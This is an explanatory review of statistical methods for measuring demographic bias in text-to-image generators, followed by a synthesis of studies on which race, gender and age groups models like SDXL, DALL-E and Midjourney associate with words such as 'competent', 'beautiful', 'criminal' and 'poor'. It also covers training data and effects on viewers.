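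Total correlation (T) is also biased upward. In the 56-cell table, 200 images with unrelated attributes would produce a T of roughly 0.11 nats by chance, though the same value in the eight-cell table was overwhelming evidence that the attributes were related.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test deals with these biases by giving chance the same small sample to work with. To test whether "reliable" differs from the neutral prompt, researchers would:

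1. Calculate the distance between the two sets of 200 images.
2. Put all 400 images together, keeping each image's race, gender and age labels attached to it.
3. Deal them at random into two new sets of 200 and calculate the distance again.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

In the example, the shuffled sets would differ by 0.09 on average and by at least the observed 0.10 about 30% of the time, so these data give no good evidence that "reliable" had any effect.

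That may be surprising, since images of older white men rose from 100 to 120. If a researcher had chosen that cell in advance, the rise would be barely significant, with a probability of about 4.5% under chance. That figure no longer applies if the researcher chose the cell after looking at all eight, because at least one of eight cells will often rise or fall this much by chance.

A general test over the eight cells would need about 640 images per prompt to detect a true difference of this size 80% of the time. A test of a single cell chosen in advance would need about 390. With 50 images per prompt, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.17, so that sample would be nearly useless for detecting an effect of this size.

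Researchers can adapt the same method to other questions. To test whether the effective number has fallen, they use the difference in entropy instead of the distance. To test whether race, gender and age are linked within one prompt, they shuffle the age labels and the gender labels separately among that prompt's images. This breaks any links between the three attributes without changing the distribution of each.

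Researchers with a downloadable model can gain some precision by generating the trait and neutral images from the same random noise. The two images then often resemble each other, so the shuffle should swap prompt labels only within each pair.

### Testing 63 adjectives

At the usual 5% threshold, 63 adjectives with no effect would produce about three significant results, and the chance of at least one would be 96%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an adjective counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0008. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 1,260 shuffles, which is one reason to run 10,000.

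The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false result, but it misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among those reported. Researchers sort the 63 probabilities from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/63. They accept that result and every result with a smaller probability. For example, a tenth-smallest probability of 0.007 would pass because its limit is 0.0079, but it would fail the Bonferroni correction.

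Neither correction helps if there are too many tests. Checking all 56 cells for all 63 adjectives means 3,528 tests, and about 176 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. It is better to run one test of the whole distribution for each adjective, and look at single cells only where that test is significant.

All 63 tests also share the same neutral images. If that set contains too few women by chance, every adjective will seem slightly more linked to women than it is. For a fixed total number of images, comparisons are most precise when the neutral prompt has about √63, or roughly eight, times as many images as each adjective. A study with 200 images per adjective would therefore generate about 1,600 neutral ones.

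### Merging cells

Researchers can also merge categories to get more images per cell, which loses little reliable information when labellers can't tell the merged groups apart. Wei and colleagues reduced the number of cells to 24 partly by putting Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one group, because their classifier confused them. In a check, 19 human raters also confused these groups, though they identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time.

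If the "reliable" images were sorted only by race and gender, leaving out age, their distance from the neutral prompt would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Merging cells can reduce this distance, because a rise in one cell may cancel a fall in the cell it joins, but can never increase it. The effective number would be 2.5 out of four instead of 4.1 out of eight, which makes the same images look more varied. Effective numbers from studies with different categories are therefore not comparable, even after rescaling.

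Researchers have to decide which categories to merge before anyone sees the results. There are many ways to merge seven races and four age bands into fewer groups, and a researcher who tried several would probably find one in which an adjective looked significant.

### MPR and the cost of finer groups

Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR, handles this problem by searching over many groupings at once and reporting the worst. Oesterling and colleagues introduced it for image search, where the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the number of results on the page. Jung and colleagues adapted it to image generators. Its general form is

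MPR = max over c in C of |average of c over generated images − average of c over the reference|

where each c is a rule that assigns a number to an image on the basis of its labels, and C is the set of rules that researchers allow.

With decision trees, a rule asks a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, such as "Male?" and "Over 40?", and gives each resulting group +1 or −1. The gap is largest when the rule gives +1 to every group that is more common in the generated images than in the reference, and −1 to every group that is less common. The differences then all add up instead of cancelling, and their sum is twice the total variation distance. For trees with ℓ questions,

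MPR = max over sets of ℓ attributes of 2D

where D is the distance calculated on those ℓ attributes alone. These are the values for "reliable":

| Questions per tree | Against equal shares | Against the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 (race) | 0.13 (age) |
| 2 | 0.90 (race and gender) | 0.18 (age with race or gender) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

MPR is easier to interpret than a distance alone because the list of attributes behind the maximum shows where the mismatch is worst. But a tree's three questions don't always cover race, gender and age. Jung and colleagues code each of seven races as a separate yes-or-no attribute, so the questions may be "Over 40?", "White?" and "East Asian?", with none about gender.

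By its formula, MPR runs from 0 to 2. When the reference has about as many women as men, MPR for gender alone can't go much above 1, yet Jung and colleagues report an average of 1.18 for gender across several occupations. Their tables may not all use the same scale, so it is safest to compare values within one table.

Trees with few questions need fewer images, but they can miss a skew completely. For example, a generator might draw only four kinds of people, in equal numbers: older white men, younger white women, younger non-white men and older non-white women. Each attribute would be evenly split, and so would each pair of attributes. Measured against equal shares, the MPR would therefore be 0 for trees with one or two questions. With three questions it would be 1, because four of the eight combinations of race, gender and age never appear.

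Using more questions makes the result more sensitive to chance. Jung and colleagues measured this with Stable Diffusion's images for "CEO". They treated the MPR from 5,000 images as the true value, estimated it 30 times from smaller sets and recorded the largest error. Errors shrank as the sets grew and were larger for deeper trees. They also prove a limit on the error, with the same trade-off. A large reference set can't make up for very few generated images, because a share estimated from 50 generated images stays imprecise however well the reference is known. However, one term of the printed formula depends only on the total number of generated and reference images, which implies that it can.

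For their main results, they generated 1,000 images per prompt and resampled them 100 times to estimate how much MPR would vary from one set of images to the next. Resampling doesn't remove MPR's upward bias. MPR is the largest of many noisy differences, so it is above zero even for a generator that matches the reference exactly. With all 56 cells and 50 images, the perfectly even generator would have an MPR of about 0.8. A permutation test against the neutral prompt corrects for this bias if researchers repeat the whole search for the worst grouping in every shuffle.

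A study can't practically examine every combination when there are many attributes. Jung and colleagues mention a case with 27 attributes and more than seven billion combinations, which would require about as many images as there are people. Race, gender and age produce far fewer combinations, so a study with 1,000 images per prompt can examine all 24 or 28 cells. Trees with fewer questions are then useful mainly for showing which attributes account for most of the difference.

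## Which traits go with which people in other generators

Later studies tested newer generators, some with far larger samples than the two 2023 studies. AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to generate 10,000 images for each of the words "intelligent", "winner", "beautiful", "poor", "criminal", "terrorist", "parent" and "sibling". They used a classifier to sort the faces into six races and two genders, and counted race and gender separately. They did not report age for these words.

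They also generated 10,000 images with the neutral prompt "a photo of a person". Of the people shown, 47% were white, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and 65% were men.

### Estimating the shares for eight words in SDXL

The paper shows the racial shares for each word as bars without numbers, but it gives their standard deviation, s, which limits what the shares can be. If pᵢ is the percentage of images showing race i, then

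s² = Σ (pᵢ − 16.7)² / 5

This formula reproduces the published value for accountants, whose six shares the researchers list. For a given s, the most common race has its highest possible share, 16.7 + 2.04s, when the other five races are equally common, and its lowest when the remaining images show as few other races as possible. For "winner", s is 32.2, so white people must make up between 80% and 82% of the images.

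The gender chart also lacks numbers, but its bars are ordered from most women to fewest and include eight occupations with published percentages. "Intelligent", for example, falls between journalists (26% women) and accountants (9%).

| Word | Most common race | Its share | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | White | 47% | 35% |
| Beautiful | White | 85–87% | 93% or more |
| Winner | White | 80–82% | 29–93% |
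| Intelligent | White | 44–62% | 9–26% |
| Sibling | White | 62–72% | 29–93% |
| Parent | White | 49–69% | 26–29% |
| Poor | Black | 31–49% | 5–9% |
| Criminal | Black | 41–58% | Almost none |
| Terrorist | Middle Eastern | 67–73% | Almost none |

The researchers included "parent" and "sibling" because neither word should favour a race or gender. Yet at least 62% of the siblings were white, compared with 47% for the neutral prompt. Differences in prompt wording may explain part of this gap. For occupations, the researchers added phrases such as "closeup headshot facing forward", which the neutral prompt lacked. If they also added them for these eight words, the phrases could have raised the share of white people for all eight.

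An earlier version of the study, *AI-generated faces free from racial and gender stereotypes* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), also reported age for 25 occupations. The most common age band was 20 to 39 for every occupation except secretary and pharmacist, and people over 60 made up more than 1% of those shown only for secretaries and managers. If trait words produce similar ages, SDXL rarely draws older white men for any trait.

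### Competence and success

SDXL linked "intelligent" with men, who made up between 74% and 91% of the images, compared with 65% for the neutral prompt. The evidence for a link with race is much weaker. White people may have been slightly less common for "intelligent" than for the neutral prompt, and were no more common than for "sibling".

"Winner" showed the opposite pattern. White people were far more common than for "sibling" or the neutral prompt, but men made up at most 71% of the images. AlDahoul and colleagues chose the word partly because people associate winning with masculine traits, but SDXL's images showed little or no sign of this association. "Winner" also describes an outcome, such as a victory in sport, more than a personality.

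In March and April 2025, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a competent person and a warm person for *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (2026). They made 64 images per prompt with each generator and labelled gender by hand. A second researcher independently labelled a fifth of the images and agreed every time.

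Overall, the neutral prompt produced more women than men, but "competent person" produced fewer. This reversal is good evidence that the adjective had an effect. The result varied between generators, and each generator's result, based on 64 images, has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study didn't measure race or age.

Weinmann and colleagues cite two related results. Using data from 2023, Messingschlager and Appel found that Midjourney drew more men when scientists were described with competence words than with warmth words. Ulloa and colleagues found that adding "intelligent" to a search for people reduced the share of women in the results of several search engines. With the older results for DALL-E 2 and Bing, these findings make the link between competence and men one of the best supported for ordinary personality words.

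### Warmth

"Warm person" produced more women than men in the same experiment. This is weaker evidence of a stereotype than the result for "competent", because the neutral prompt also produced more women than men. The result shows an effect of "warm" only if the share of women is clearly higher than for the neutral prompt in the same generator.

The neutral result also differs from the 65% men that AlDahoul and colleagues found in SDXL. Weinmann and colleagues combined results from three generators and asked for a portrait, so either the other generators or the wording could explain the difference. They had predicted that men would outnumber women overall.

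"Emotional" is one of the words that brought up more women in Bing searches. But when Jung and colleagues tested six words in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the largest imbalance for "emotional" concerned white people, not women. That result could reflect the generators' usual racial mix, because the test compared the images with a balanced set of photographs rather than with images from a neutral prompt.

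Weinmann and colleagues also found that everyone DALL-E 3 drew was smiling, while almost nobody in Midjourney's images was. Smiles can change the ages that labellers assign. A study comparing the ages of warm people across these two generators would therefore need to check whether smiling explained any difference.

### Attractiveness

By the classifier's labels, the word "beautiful" narrowed the range of people in SDXL's images, mostly to white women. At least 85% of the images showed white people and at least 93% showed women. The researchers counted race and gender separately, but these figures imply that at least 78% of the images showed white women, compared with at most 35% for the neutral prompt.

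Jung and colleagues counted race, gender and age together. They generated 1,000 images per word with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "the portrait photo of a poor person". Classifiers based on CLIP labelled the images, and the researchers calculated MPR, the largest gap between the images and a reference, here FairFace's test photographs. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from decision trees with one question and the second from trees with three.

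| Word | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Poor | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Terrorist | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.47 / 0.79 |
| Thug | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.80 |

These values appear to be half of what the printed formula would give. FairFace's test photographs are 53% male, so a set of images showing only men would score 0.94 on gender alone under the formula. SDXL drew almost no women for "terrorist" in the study by AlDahoul and colleagues, yet the value here is 0.47, exactly half. The one-question values can therefore be read as simple differences in share.

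For "attractive" in SDXL, the largest gap was 0.73, for white people. They make up 19% of FairFace's test photographs, so a gap that large must mean they were overrepresented, at about 92% of the images. The same calculation gives about 85% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Part of SDXL's gap comes from the generator's default. If 47% of the people it generates without any adjective are white, the neutral prompt would already produce 28 of the 73 percentage points.

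AlDahoul and colleagues report that Bianchi and colleagues had earlier found the same link between attractiveness and white people in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jung and colleagues describe that earlier work on traits as qualitative, so it mainly serves as independent support for the direction of the effect. In all these cases the word describes looks, so the results show whose looks the generators treat as attractive, not which people they associate with a personality.

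### Crime and threat

SDXL generated almost only men for "criminal" and "terrorist", so each race's share of these images is also the share of men of that race. Black men made up 41% to 58% of the images for "criminal", compared with at most 33% for the neutral prompt. Middle Eastern men made up 67% to 73% of the images for "terrorist", compared with at most 12% for the neutral prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues found no white people among the images for "terrorist".

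Jung and colleagues' results for "terrorist" in SDXL agree with AlDahoul and colleagues' on gender but less closely on race. Jung and colleagues' three questions concerned men, Indian people and Middle Eastern people, and the three-question value of 0.79 implies that roughly nine in ten images showed men from one of those two groups. But the one-question value of 0.47 means that at most about 58% showed Middle Eastern people, well below the 67% needed to match AlDahoul and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, and telling Middle Eastern faces from similar-looking groups is one of the hardest tasks in racial labelling. The combined finding, that SDXL draws terrorists as Middle Eastern or Indian men, is more reliable than either exact share.

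Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 depicted terrorists as brown men with beards. Jung and colleagues' figures for that version neither confirm nor contradict this. The three questions with the largest gap concerned men, Black people and East Asian people, and a value of 0.61 is about what one would expect if nearly everyone depicted were a man who was neither Black nor East Asian. Those men could be Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino and white in any proportions.

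The link between "thug" and Black people, which Bianchi and colleagues also reported, varied strongly between versions of Stable Diffusion. In version 1.4, the one-question value of 0.81 for Black people implies that about 95% of the "thug" images showed them. In version 2.1, at most about 61% did.

*Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* found a similar difference between models for prompts about gang violence. Across all models, 25% of the gang-violence images showed Black people, compared with 12% of images overall. In Stable Diffusion 3, however, 0.42% of the gang-violence images showed Black people and 48% showed white people. Results for one version of Stable Diffusion therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

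Words for an unpleasant personality have given different results from words for crime. Fraser and colleagues found that "threatening" produced lighter-skinned people in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and in *Draw an Ugly Person*, "cruel" and "selfish" produced only white people. A generator that draws criminals as Black men may therefore draw cruel people as white. This may be because captions containing "criminal" or "terrorist" often come from news photographs, while "cruel" may appear more often beside fictional villains. None of these studies tested that explanation.

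### Poverty

"Poor" gives the most consistent results of any word across generators. Fraser and colleagues found that it produced darker-skinned men in DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In SDXL, 91% to 95% of the people generated were men, and Black people were the largest racial group.

AlDahoul and colleagues write that a majority of the "poor" images showed Black people, but the standard deviation implies a share of at most 49%. The increase over the neutral prompt's 33% could be anywhere from 0 to 16 percentage points. The drop in the share of white people is more certain, from 47% to at most 37%.

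The racial mix for "poor" was also slightly more even than for the neutral prompt, with a standard deviation of 15.9 compared with about 19. Adding "poor" changed which race was most common but did not concentrate the images in fewer races. It did concentrate them by gender, so the combined distribution of race and gender could still be narrower than for the neutral prompt.

Age appears to matter more than race for "poor". Jung and colleagues' largest single gap for the word in SDXL, 0.53, was for old people. Only about a quarter of FairFace's test photographs show people of 40 or over, so a gap that large must mean SDXL showed too many old people. With three questions, about men, old people and Black people, the value rose only to 0.56. Older Black men are rare in FairFace, so at that value they can make up at most about 60% of SDXL's images. Fraser and colleagues also found older people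 for "poor" in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

### Which associations recur

| Association | Generators that show it | Generators that don't, or that reverse it | Kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and men | DALL-E 2; SDXL; DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL combined | No reversal, but the effect varies between generators | Personality |
| Warmth and women | DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 2 in one of two studies | Personality |
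| Hostility and darker skin | None | DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 show lighter skin for "threatening" | Personality |
| Attractiveness and white people | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, SDXL | No reversal | Looks |
| Crime and Black people | Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3, for gang violence | Crime |
| Poverty and darker-skinned or Black men | DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | No reversal | Status |

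The associations that recur for personality words are all with gender. The strongest associations with race come from words for looks, crime and status, which can change who appears in a picture for reasons unrelated to personality. Most of the evidence on race also comes from versions of Stable Diffusion, so those results are not fully independent.

Balestri's counts for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image cover only neutral prompts. They don't measure the effect of adding a trait word, but they do indicate which effects a test could detect. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 99% women for "a person, photorealistic", so a link between warmth and women would be almost undetectable, because the share could rise by only one percentage point. A link between competence and men could produce a much larger change. About 96% of the people in the Google model's images were already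 white, so a link between attractiveness and whiteness would also be hard to detect.

### The evidence on training data

Most of these studies suggest that training data is the main cause of the associations. The strongest evidence is that generators from different companies share some associations, and that Bing's image search linked competence with men years earlier. Online pictures and captions are a plausible common source.

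Research on language models offers indirect support. According to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied online images and also had ChatGPT write and rate about 35,000 résumés. ChatGPT made the women slightly younger and less experienced, and rated older men as better candidates. This suggests that models can learn a link between age and gender from online material, though ChatGPT's résumés don't show what an image generator would draw.

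AlDahoul and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They took a random sample from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B, the web collection they describe as SDXL's training data. They kept images with the keyword "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man", cropped out the faces and discarded the smallest. This left 88,714 faces, which they compared with SDXL's images for the neutral prompt.

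| | LAION-5B sample | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63% | 47% |
| Black | 11% | 33% |
| Men | 50% | 65% |

The researchers conclude that the training data can't fully explain SDXL's biases. The sharpening effect doesn't explain these differences either, because White people were the majority in the sample but became rarer in SDXL's images, and neither gender had a majority to amplify. Classification errors probably can't explain why the share of Black people tripled, since Black faces were among the easiest for the classifier to label.

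But the sample is a poor match for the prompt. It includes pictures chosen for the keywords "woman" and "man", while the prompt uses "a person", and pictures with "person" in the caption may show a different mix of people. This mismatch could produce all three differences in the table even if SDXL reproduced its training data perfectly.

For traits, the relevant comparison is between training pictures captioned "intelligent" or "criminal" and the images generated for those words. Seshadri and colleagues made this kind of comparison for "engineer" and found fewer women in the generated images than in the training images. AlDahoul and colleagues made it only for the neutral prompt, so their result does not show how much of any trait association comes from captions.

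Further training can largely override these associations. SDXL-Inc, a modified generator with separate weights for each race and gender, was trained on pictures of occupations, without any trait words. Even so, the standard deviation of the racial shares fell from 32.2 to 2.6 for "winner" and from 22.0 to 4.7 for "intelligent".

For "terrorist", it fell only from 27.9 to 11.0, the least even result of the eight words. Either the word partly overrode the chosen weights, or it added beards and clothes that led the classifier to label other men as Middle Eastern. The experiment doesn't show where the original association came from in either case, because new training could override an association whatever its source.

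### Effects on viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) also ran four preregistered experiments on whether such pictures influence viewers. They recruited US residents whose first language was English. Participants looked at six generated images, described the person in each, and then estimated a percentage.

| Participants estimated the share of | Stereotyped images | Varied images |
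|---|---|---|
| US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are white | Six white people | One person of each of six races |
| US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men who have beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Six women with head coverings | Three women with and three without |

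For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images. Compared with them, participants who saw varied images gave lower estimates on all four questions. Those who saw stereotyped images gave higher estimates on every question except the one about white workers, where the difference was not significant.

The researchers describe these changes as increases and reductions in bias, but they measured whether estimates moved up or down, not whether they became more accurate. If most American dietitians are white, for example, a set of images in which only one of six dietitians is white could move people's estimates further from the truth.

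The stereotyped sets were also more extreme than SDXL's usual output. All six chefs in the stereotyped set were white, compared with 61% of the chefs in SDXL's images. The difference was negligible for tailors, since more than 99% of the tailors SDXL drew were men. Ordinary use of SDXL could therefore affect people less than the experiment did for some occupations, although people may see many more than six images over time.

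Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the images, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. They had also just described the race and gender, or the beard or head covering, of each person in the images, which may have made the purpose of the final question easy to guess.

Half of the participants who saw images were told that AI had generated them, and the rest that an artist had made them. The attribution made no significant difference. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect medium-sized effects, so a label could still have a small effect. But the result gives little reason to expect that labelling pictures as AI-generated would stop them from influencing viewers.

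*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who interacted with biased algorithms became more biased in their own perceptual and emotional judgements, which did not concern demographics. The paper also notes that generated pictures in advertisements, presentations and social media can reach people who never use a generator.

None of AlDahoul and colleagues' four experiments used a personality word. A direct test for traits would show people pictures generated for "a competent person" and then ask them to judge the competence of unfamiliar men and women. These results can't replace that test, because it is probably easier to change someone's estimate of how many accountants are men than their judgment of a particular woman's competence.
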